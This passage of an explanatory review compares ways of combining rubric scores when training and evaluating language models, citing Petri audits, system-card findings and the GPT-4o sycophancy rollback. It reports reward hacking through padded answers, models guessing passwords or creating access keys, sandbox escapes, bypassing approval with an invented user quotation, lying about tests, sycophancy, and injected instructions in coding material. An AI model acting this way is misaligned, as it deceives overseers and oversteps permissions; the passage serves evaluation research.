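In one test case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two physician criteria apply. The answer should recommend care urgently enough, without alarming the parent or burying the referral in text. It should also ask for the missing details or give advice for each likely situation. The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria.

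The researchers attribute this to compensation. A sum gives a fixed reward for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink fluids may have equal weight, even though a small model can produce the reminder almost every time and often gets the decision wrong. The model can then gain more by adding reminders than by improving the decision.

The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Because a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about a point, the last two changes are indistinguishable from noise.

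The fall in appropriateness doesn't seem to be a quirk of the scale. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels on these criteria almost as closely as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of good care. A dimension earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

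$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

The set $I_k$ contains the criteria in dimension $k$, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is their combined weight, ignoring minus signs. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, so a single failure makes the product 0, which logicians call a conjunctive rule.

Suppose that the model meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$, and let $W$ be the total weight of all the dimensions. If $p_i$ rises, the expected reward rises by the same amount multiplied by the weight share of dimension $k$ and by the chance that its other criteria all hold:

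$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_k}{W} \times \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

In an invented example, one dimension holds half of the total weight and contains three equally weighted criteria for the feverish baby. The last two columns show how many points out of 100 the model gains, on average, if it becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet the criterion.

| Criterion | Chance of meeting it now | Gain under a sum | Gain under the conjunctive rule |
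|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 30% | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| Asks the baby's age | 50% | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| Mentions fluids | 90% | 1.67 | 0.75 |

The calculation for the first row is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0225. Within a dimension, the conjunctive rule always gives the largest gain for the criterion the model meets least often.

The drawback of rewarding a dimension only when all its criteria are met is a weak training signal when the model fails most of them. If a dimension has ten criteria, each met independently half the time, the chance of meeting the other nine is 1 in 512, so improving on the tenth barely raises the average reward. When the researchers merged every criterion into one dimension, about two thirds of the groups of answers sampled in training had identical rewards, so the algorithm could learn nothing from those groups.

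ProRubric also gives each dimension a failure clause, a condition that cancels that dimension's points whatever else the answer contains. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it grouped 32 criteria into four dimensions: emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency recognition dimension fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. In practice, a language model rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph, so the product in the formula is an idealisation.

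Compensation remains possible between dimensions. An answer that fails emergency recognition but passes the other three still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

The table compares several versions of the reward on the medical questions. Scores for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
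| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one verdict on the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, and judging the whole list with a single verdict recovers nearly 40%. ProRubric does no better than the single verdict on appropriateness and remains 17 points below the untrained model. On the fever question, though, its answer was about half as long as the sum-trained model's and met both physician criteria.

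The revised version tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, yet appropriateness stayed as low as before. ProRubric's benefit does not depend on all-or-nothing scoring, because a version with partial credit for each dimension reached 36.3. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from avoiding scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

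ProRubric mostly slows the decline rather than preventing it. In a repeat of the training, the sum-trained model's appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. The ProRubric model's score was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3.

Mahmoud and colleagues, who saw a similar reversal, attributed it to what rubrics leave out, and one of the new results supports that explanation. Adding a single criterion to the sum, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping achieved. The researchers discount this result because the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria. But a developer can write such a criterion too, and adding it to ProRubric raised that method's score to 43.1. Both the missing criterion and the summing of scores seem to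 matter.

Another comparison suggests that the strength of optimisation also matters. A separate copy of the model was trained to imitate a public set of answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, higher than the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers optimises for the rubric score far less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The comparison is not clean, because the answers came from outside the model. Imitation also lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

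### Where the sum did not fail

The researchers repeated the training in three other domains and scored all four domains on the same general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. These scores are on a different scale from the medical results above.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with a weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
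| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved when the scores were summed, though the researchers could not explain why. Dialogue declined only slightly, and two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's dialogue. The same judges disagreed on science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model's more complete answers, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs.

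Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't fake by mentioning the right term. Of 300 edits that only named an item, 195 left the reward unchanged. Regrouping the original criteria recovered few of the lost points in this domain, and ProRubric's rewritten dimensions recovered more. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards covering many findings, the plain sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1). Adding up criteria is reasonable when the user wants breadth.

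### One verdict on the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had already compared a weighted sum with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, gives these results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
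|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| One rating with rubric, by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| One rating with rubric, by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

With the same rubrics, the overall rating scored higher than the sum in every comparison, though the science scores varied by 2 to 5 points between runs of the test. With a sum, the science results were no better than with no rubric at all. In the version published in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that their best method beats a rubric-free rating by up to 31% on HealthBench (28% in the first version) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (13% in the first version). In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the HealthBench score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), so careful weights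 may matter less than the people who set them expect.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, seems at first to contradict this. NAVER trained a medical model with each method for 200 steps. The adjusted scores below include HealthBench's penalty for long answers.

| Reward | HealthBench Hard | Adjusted for length | HealthBench Professional | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
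| Weighted sum | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One rating with rubric | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

The model trained on summed scores met 89.6% of the criteria it was rewarded for, compared with 72.9% for the model trained on an overall rating, and its answers were about twice as long. The team suggests that an overall rating stops rising once meeting further criteria no longer changes the judge's opinion, while a sum still adds reward for each one. They chose the overall rating for their final model.

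Length probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, models trained with a single verdict on the whole list gave answers only slightly shorter than those from models trained with the sum of the separate scores (10,700 characters against 11,700), but the answers were clearly more appropriate.

The holistic verdict beats the formula in these results, whereas Kuncel and colleagues found the reverse, but the settings differ in two ways. Their experts and formulas worked from the same information, while here a judge that rates an answer as a whole sees the full text, including any padding that no criterion mentions, and the sum contains only the marks. The job applicants in their work also had not been trained against the formula.

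A developer who wants to keep a readable profile can have the judge mark each criterion separately for the record and still train on the overall rating. The record would then show what the answer contained, but not why it received its reward.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

A sum is easier to read than a verdict, but its weights can mislead. Many systems don't use yes-or-no marks. They use the judge's confidence, measured as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the reward gain of criterion $k$ as the gap between its average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't:

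$$\Delta_k = \bar{D}_k^{\,\text{met}} - \bar{D}_k^{\,\text{unmet}}$$

Here $\bar{D}_k$ is the judge's average score on the criterion. Suppose a judge has high confidence about whether an answer has a summary, with a gap of 30, and lower confidence about whether its reasoning is sound, with a gap of 6. If the two criteria have equal weight, the summary counts five times as much as the reasoning. For Mistral-7B, a small judge, the gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

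Rescaling the criteria made the judge's rankings less accurate. When the team used the true labels to give every criterion the same gap, the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This rescaling resembles Kahneman's advice to put predictors on comparable scales. It also magnifies noise. If both scores in the example have random errors of about 6, dividing by their gaps of 30 and 6 leaves an error of 0.2 for the summary and 1.0 for the reasoning, so the less reliable score now adds more error to the total.

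To see when the imbalance does harm, the team split the difference in reward between two answers into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ depends on how many more criteria answer $i$ truly meets than answer $j$, $G_{ij}$ on whether those criteria have large or small gaps, and $E_{ij}$ on the judge's remaining errors. The judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

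Fan and colleagues' alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, estimates a typical low and a typical high score for each group of answers and cuts off anything beyond them. This limits how far one very confident mark can outweigh the others. It ranked answers better than the other methods they compared and gave the best score on a writing benchmark when used as a reward. However, they define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. Their method makes the total reflect the checklist more closely, but high marks on some criteria can still make up for low marks on others.

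### Weights that change with the prompt

Rather than choosing weights by hand, developers can learn them from preferences. An influential design came from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Their reward model, ArmoRM, scores each answer on 19 named objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety. A small second network, the gating network, then chooses the weights. Leaving aside a final correction for bias, the reward is:

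$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s_k(x, y), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x) = 1$$

Here $s_k(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on objective $k$, and $g_k(x)$ is the weight the gating network gives objective $k$ for prompt $x$. For example, the weight for safety might be much higher for a question about medicines than for a request for a poem.

*reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for studying reward models, notes that the gating network's weights depend only on the prompt. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is therefore an ordinary weighted sum. A high score on one attribute can still offset a low score on another, so the gating network does not block bad answers, despite its name. If a question about medicines gets weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for detail, an answer with 2 for safety and 9 for detail scores 4.1, the same as an answer with 5 for safety and 2 for detail. Reinforcement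 learning of the kind used in these studies compares answers to the same prompt, so varying the weights between prompts does not prevent this.

In 2024, ArmoRM had the best results on RewardBench, ahead of GPT-4 as a judge and close to a reward model about 40 times its size. It no longer leads, and plain classifiers that return one number now outscore many larger judges. In 2026, ArmoRM appears mostly as an object of study, for example as one of the five reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*.

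Some trained models use named scores in a simpler way. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (November 2026) scores five fixed dimensions and averages the scores with equal weight. This makes the combination easy to explain, but the weights can't change to suit the prompt. It also doesn't explain the individual scores, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* criticises models of this kind for that opacity.

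### What each rule makes easy to game and to explain

The two invented transcripts from the payment system illustrate the differences. In transcript A, the agent failed to repair the fault but reported its tests honestly, while in transcript B it repaired the fault but lied about the tests.

| Rule | Result for A and B | Easiest way to game it | What a developer can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Tie, 0.5 each | Collect easy criteria to make up for a hard one | The exact share of each criterion |
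| Conjunctive groups, one for the repair and one for honesty | Tie, 0.5 each | Give up on one group and complete the other | Which group failed |
| Gate that requires truthful test reports | A wins | Fool the judge on the one criterion that matters most | The single reason for rejection |
| Pareto rule | No verdict | Excel on one easy dimension, so that no rival is better on all | Why the winner won, if there is one |
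| Trained weights | Depends on the preference data | Exploit biases in the preferences | The weights, but not why the network chose them |
| One overall verdict | Depends on the judge | Find whatever impresses the judge | The judge's stated reasons, which may not be its real ones |

A gate is the only rule in the table that guarantees the lie can't be offset. But it depends heavily on one judgement, because a judge that believes the false report lets B through with full credit for the repair. In training, a gate the model rarely passes has the same weakness as a large conjunctive group, because most answers receive a reward of zero.

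The Pareto rule, which Huynh and colleagues used to compare essays, can seldom rank two options when there are many dimensions. If scores on five dimensions are independent and never tie, one of two answers beats the other on all five only 1 time in 16. The same problem arises when comparing model releases. Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on misuse but better than earlier models on false reports, so a Pareto rule probably could not rank them.

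Developers can use different rules for training and release. A release decision happens once per model and doesn't need a graded signal, so a strict limit on false test reports doesn't interfere with learning. But a developer who keeps retraining and retesting until a model passes is selecting for models that meet the limit, much as training selects for behaviour that earns reward, though with far fewer attempts.

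## What developers can do with each kind of result

A result is actionable if it helps a developer find the cause of a fault, choose a change, and confirm that the change worked without doing damage elsewhere. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that single scores give little insight into why a model succeeded or failed. But a profile doesn't show causes either. A developer who sees a score of 2 out of 10 for honesty knows where to look but still has to work out what went wrong.

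### Petri, a profile in regular use

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how models behave in risky situations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on it to test whether models will sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that people outside the company will trust the results.

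An audit with Petri has four steps:

1. A researcher describes a situation to test in a paragraph of plain language.
2. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user, simulates any tools and talks to the model under test. If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can go back and try another.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on many dimensions.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

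According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool comes with more than 170 situations and 38 dimensions. The dimensions include unprompted sycophancy, awareness of being tested and admirable behaviour, and users can add their own. Each dimension gets a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages, so a developer who sees a bad score can go directly to the messages it was based on.

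Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a larger audit with the same three roles. The audit ran about 4,100 sessions per model, and the judge scored them on several dozen dimensions. One of these, "misaligned behavior", is a catch-all that the judge scores directly from the transcript, not by adding up the other scores. Anthropic reports it beside the profile.

The judge scores almost every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of situations. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models, which means a developer can't read a low average as proof that a behaviour is rare.

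Researchers have checked whether judges of this kind agree with each other and whether they show favouritism. Three judges scoring Petri-style audits agreed fairly well on sycophancy and reward hacking, but hardly at all on realism. Anthropic tests for favouritism by asking its models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling them either that Claude wrote the transcript or that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude was the writer, making it the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. The audit's judge was the earlier Mythos 5. Neither check shows that people would give the same scores.

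### Finding the cause

At Petri's launch, Anthropic used it to investigate whistleblowing. Several models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, had tried to report wrongdoing they found in the files. The researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time. Taking away the model's explicit freedom to act had the largest effect, and cut GPT-5's score from about 0.25 to below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also mattered whether the company's leaders were complicit and how serious the wrongdoing was. Some models tried to report harmless practices, such as putting sugar in candy.

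The whistleblowing score alone did not reveal these triggers, but it gave the researchers a specific outcome to measure. An overall misalignment score would have been harder to interpret, because removing a model's freedom to act could also change many other behaviours.

Sometimes the pattern across dimensions suggests an explanation. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a step that required human approval, but it slightly less often explored the limits of its permissions without a reason. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is too eager to finish tasks rather than seeking control for its own sake. The two explanations call for different training, and adding the two scores together would have hidden the pattern.

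Sometimes the most useful breakdown is by something other than quality. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security, hid malicious instructions in material that the model read while coding. The attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, which makes Fable 5.1 look much less secure.

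However, when a safety filter flags a request as related to hacking, Fable passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a stronger attacker, the overall success rate rose to 56.87%, but no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter may have left Fable with the easier cases, but a developer still has good reason to examine the handover before retraining Fable. Separate scores for honesty, caution and helpfulness would not have identified the handover as a possible cause.

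### Choosing a change

The same system card describes a fix that began with people reading transcripts. Early in training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff noticed that some tasks rewarded destructive actions. In these tasks, the model had to operate a desktop computer but reached a login screen for which it had no password. It could earn reward by guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys.

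The team then built a test with new tasks to see whether the habit had spread. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to get past the login screen in every task. Anthropic audited all its computer-use training environments and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. It removed these from future training runs until it could fix them, and added new environments that discourage cheating. It also found that its earlier checks had failed because it had tested the environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes, and had not retested old environments after improving the checks.

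A named dimension was not enough to find this problem. Anthropic measured credential misuse by Mythos 5.1 in several places, with very different results.

| Where Anthropic looked | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environments also used to train the oldest models compared | Clear cases of using or seeking forbidden credentials | None |
| All training environments | The same | 0.43% of episodes |
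| New tasks with a login screen and no password | Any attempt to obtain credentials | 100% of tasks |

A developer who saw only the first row would have found nothing to fix. The last row shows the problem, but a test that every model fails completely can't be used to rank models or detect partial improvement. To do that, the team also had to measure severity, and it found that Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs.

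### Confirming that the change worked

Developers can repeat a narrow measure across releases to see whether a behaviour is becoming less common. One such measure is how often a model uses credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it is supposed to work. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox so that a model could get out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a rate of 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

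The order of events is a reason to be cautious about crediting the improvement to the removal of the faulty training environments. Mythos 5.1 came between these two models, and Anthropic announced the removal only for later training runs. Yet on the audit's measure of sandbox escapes, Mythos 5.1 was already far below Mythos 5 and about level with Opus 5. Something else must have produced that earlier improvement. The audit's measure differs from the one behind the 39% and 3.1%, so the figures don't form a single trend.

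cheema's objection about awareness of being tested applies here too. If the model recognises a weakened sandbox as a test and behaves better for that reason, the rate in real use could be higher than 3.1%. Petri's developers have tried to reduce this problem with an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use.

The sandbox rate also can't show whether a repair made other behaviour worse. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims about finished work than earlier models, but it was more likely to lie when a developer's instructions called for it. Developers have to rerun the other tests to catch changes like this. Meridian Labs estimates that a full Petri audit typically takes a few hours. Running just the sycophancy scenarios is faster, but it would only show whether the intended repair worked.

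When Anthropic repeated its audit of Fable 5.1 with the safety filters active, several scores became slightly worse because the filters passed some requests to other models, which answered ones that Fable 5.1 would have refused. Those models were also less able to give dangerous help, so a worse willingness score did not necessarily mean more danger.

### Recording what an agent did

Unlike Petri's scores, which mostly grade behaviour, another kind of profile only describes it. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act·Onomy, a set of labels for the steps an agent takes. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and reasoning, which divide into 46 narrower actions and 120 specific ones. The team derived the labels from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. A language model applies them to an agent's log and quotes the passage that supports each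 label.

Two researchers labelled 20 new sentences and agreed closely on the broad actions, with a kappa of 0.87, and less closely on the narrower ones, with a kappa of 0.72. The language model's agreement with the main researcher was 0.74 for the broad actions and 0.71 for the narrower ones. These sentences came from research papers, and an agent's log is probably harder to label.

In one run, an agent called SWE-agent was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. It noted that testing the fix would be wise but that it couldn't run a server, and it submitted the fix anyway. The fix failed. The team looked for the same sequence in 32 other runs and found it in 4 of the 16 that failed and 1 of the 16 that succeeded.

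A pass rate counts all 16 failures the same way, but the labels show that in four of them the agent submitted work after recognising that it lacked something it needed. Those four suggest a specific change, such as giving the agent a place to run tests or requiring it to report what it left untested. The labels also identify a success that may have been partly luck. But there are too few cases to establish that submitting work this way causes failure. If it were unrelated to success, chance alone would produce a gap in success rates at least this large about a third of the time.

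Other results from the same study are harder to act on. Reasoning made up 24.0% of the labelled steps for HyperAgent and 15.7% for SWE-agent, but nobody knows what the right share is, and the two agents worked on different samples of problems. Gao and colleagues accept that using the labels for diagnosis needs more validation.

### Feedback on a single answer

Criteria can also help a writer, human or model, revise a single answer. A score of "5 out of 10" doesn't show what to change, while "does not ask the baby's age" identifies the missing sentence. TICK, the 2024 checklist project, had models check their own answers against a checklist and revise them, and reported that the answers improved.

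This is weaker support for profiles in development than it may seem, because rewriting an answer requires knowing what is missing from it, while repairing a model requires knowing why it keeps leaving that out. Revision could also reproduce the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found in training if a model adds a sentence for every unmet criterion and makes the answer worse overall.

### Where a single score is more useful

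Some tasks require a ranking but not a diagnosis, such as when a developer chooses among 50 saved versions of a model or a program picks the best of 16 answers. A profile provides a ranking only after its separate scores are combined into one.

A single score is also better suited to a first check for regressions. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on all 38 of Petri's dimensions, and a developer investigates any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time. On average, 1.9 dimensions will raise a false alarm. If the dimensions are independent, the chance of at least one is

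$$1 - 0.95^{38} \approx 0.86$$

One overall score, tested the same way, raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Stricter limits for each dimension would reduce the false alarms but make real changes harder to detect.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the Mythos 5.1 system card, and the review noted that the draft omitted a borderline result on one dimension concerning sensitive content. Anthropic replied that it had left the result out because it was within the noise. A developer that measures dozens of dimensions has to make many such decisions, and readers see only the results it keeps.

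The two kinds of result work well in sequence. The slightly worse overall score for Mythos 5.1 justified a closer look, and the separate scores then showed, among other things, that the model was more willing to believe users who claimed authorisation without proof. A developer can write training examples to address that problem, but could not tell from the overall score alone which examples to write.

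Developers also need a single number to apply a threshold, but a threshold settles a decision only if they fix it beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic's tests of biological risk on this point. In one exercise, teams produced reports with the model's help, and graders gave each a composite score. The composite identified the best report, but no report received more than 3 out of 10 on a separate score for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below the company's higher risk threshold, but wants the company to say what result would have crossed it.

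### Whether the dimensions predict anything

Critics of profiles object that people usually choose the dimensions by intuition, and a dimension that sounds important may not predict the outcome a developer cares about. A shop might score its sales assistant on warmth, clarity and product knowledge, improve all three, and sell no more. The subscore test can't detect this problem because it doesn't involve an outside outcome. To find out whether the dimensions predict sales, the shop would have to compare the scores with what customers later bought.

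Anthropic conceded part of the objection when it launched Petri, saying that the tool's metrics did not fully capture what it wanted from models. Some evidence suggests that one of Petri's dimensions corresponds to behaviour in real use. The audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass approval, and Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which the Fable version of the same model did so. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. But a few cases can't show that a higher score on this dimension predicts more incidents.

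The results for honesty are less encouraging. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in the audit, but less honest than recent ones on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For example, the model would claim that the moon landing was faked when instructed to, if it judged the falsehood harmless. Both results may be correct, since they concern different situations, but a developer could not have predicted one from the other.

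Single scores do not necessarily predict better. If a developer wants to predict sales, a score trained on sales would have the right target, but one trained on people's preferences between answers might do no better than a score for warmth.

The claim that developers repair models faster or better with a profile is based mainly on practice, such as the repairs at Anthropic. Staff there also had full transcripts, written justifications and training records, so it isn't clear how much the separate scores contributed. A single score with a justification that cites particular messages might have helped them find the same faults.

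An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Two groups of developers would receive the same faulty model and transcripts. One group would also see a profile, and the other an overall score with written reasons about as long as the profile. The researchers would then compare how long each group took to find the fault, and how many other behaviours each repair made worse. They would use deliberately misaligned models, which researchers already use to test audits, because the causes of their faults are known.

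## How each approach handles failures nobody listed

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

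### Why OpenAI's tests missed the fault

OpenAI's standard tests resembled a profile, with separate evaluations for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, so no test could delay a release because of it. OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a fault to avoid in its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o.

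OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. This gave something closer to a single score, based on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. The users seemed to like the new model. People who enjoy flattery approve of a model that flatters them, so flattery can raise an approval score even though it is a fault.

The same preference had entered the training through a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that the new reward and these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

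Some expert testers came closest to noticing the problem when they said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The case suggests that a skilled person forming an overall impression can notice a fault that a profile and a popularity measure both miss. It doesn't show how reliable such impressions are, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine.

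Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release tests. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's impression. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had said in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would also give long-term user satisfaction more weight in feedback. The new evaluations should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but hands-on testing is more likely to catch a fault that nobody measures yet.

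### A proof that every fixed list misses something

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that no fixed list of criteria can cover every possible goal. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite this work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex rewards. Take any finite set of criteria $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, each of which assigns a number to every pair of a question and an answer. Then there is some true reward $R$ for which

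$$\min_{\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_n,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - \textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i c_i - \beta\big)^2\Big] = \text{Var}(R)$$

Here the $\alpha_i$ are weights, $\beta$ is a constant and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The variance $\text{Var}(R)$ is the error from guessing the average reward every time. The best weighted sum therefore predicts $R$ no better than a constant, and its correlation with $R$ is zero.

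The proof represents each criterion, minus its average, as a vector with one coordinate for each question-answer pair. Two criteria are uncorrelated when their vectors are at right angles. The vectors of $n$ criteria span at most $n$ dimensions, so a space with more than $n$ dimensions contains a nonzero vector at right angles to all of them, which the proof takes as $R$.

In an invented example about sycophancy, the two criteria are whether the answer agrees with the user and whether the user is right. The four combinations of yes and no are equally common. Subtracting each criterion's average turns each yes into ½ and each no into −½. The true reward is 1 for agreeing with a user who is right or correcting one who is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

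| Case | Agrees with user | User is right | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved agreement | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Flattery | ½ | −½ | −1 |
| Needless contradiction | −½ | ½ | −1 |
| Useful correction | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Multiplying the first criterion by the reward in each row and adding the results gives ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ = 0. Doing the same with the second criterion gives ½ + ½ − ½ − ½ = 0. So no weighted sum of the two criteria correlates with what the overseer wants.

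The theorem covers only weighted sums. In the example, a rule that checks whether the two marks match recovers the true reward perfectly, so the profile contains the necessary information and the sum discards it. But if two answers have the same profile and differ in value, for example because only one leaks card numbers, no rule for combining the scores can separate them.

A frozen single score has the same weakness because it also assigns a fixed number to each pair. It is a list with one criterion, so the theorem applies with $n = 1$. In the example, the vectors have three dimensions once the averages are removed, so two criteria leave one direction uncovered and a single score leaves two. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a single score, but covering more directions doesn't make the profile better in practice, because a well-trained single score might match the true reward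 exactly.

Gupta and colleagues propose CARMO, a method in which a language model writes new criteria for each question. They conjecture informally that a system able to generate new criteria can avoid the failure. But if the language model and its instructions never change, and its output involves no randomness, CARMO is still a fixed function from a question and an answer to a number, so the theorem applies to it too. To escape the theorem, a system has to change when evidence of a new fault arrives.

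The theorem also doesn't show how often the problem occurs, since the reward it constructs may be one that nobody holds. Gupta and colleagues present it as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in practice.

### Adding criteria while a model trains

Some training methods do revise the rubric as new behaviour appears. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, introduce OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria at every training step:

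1. The model in training and a control model answer the same prompt. The control is either the starting model or the version from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
3. The system merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marks the answers on the old and new criteria, and the algorithm then updates the model.

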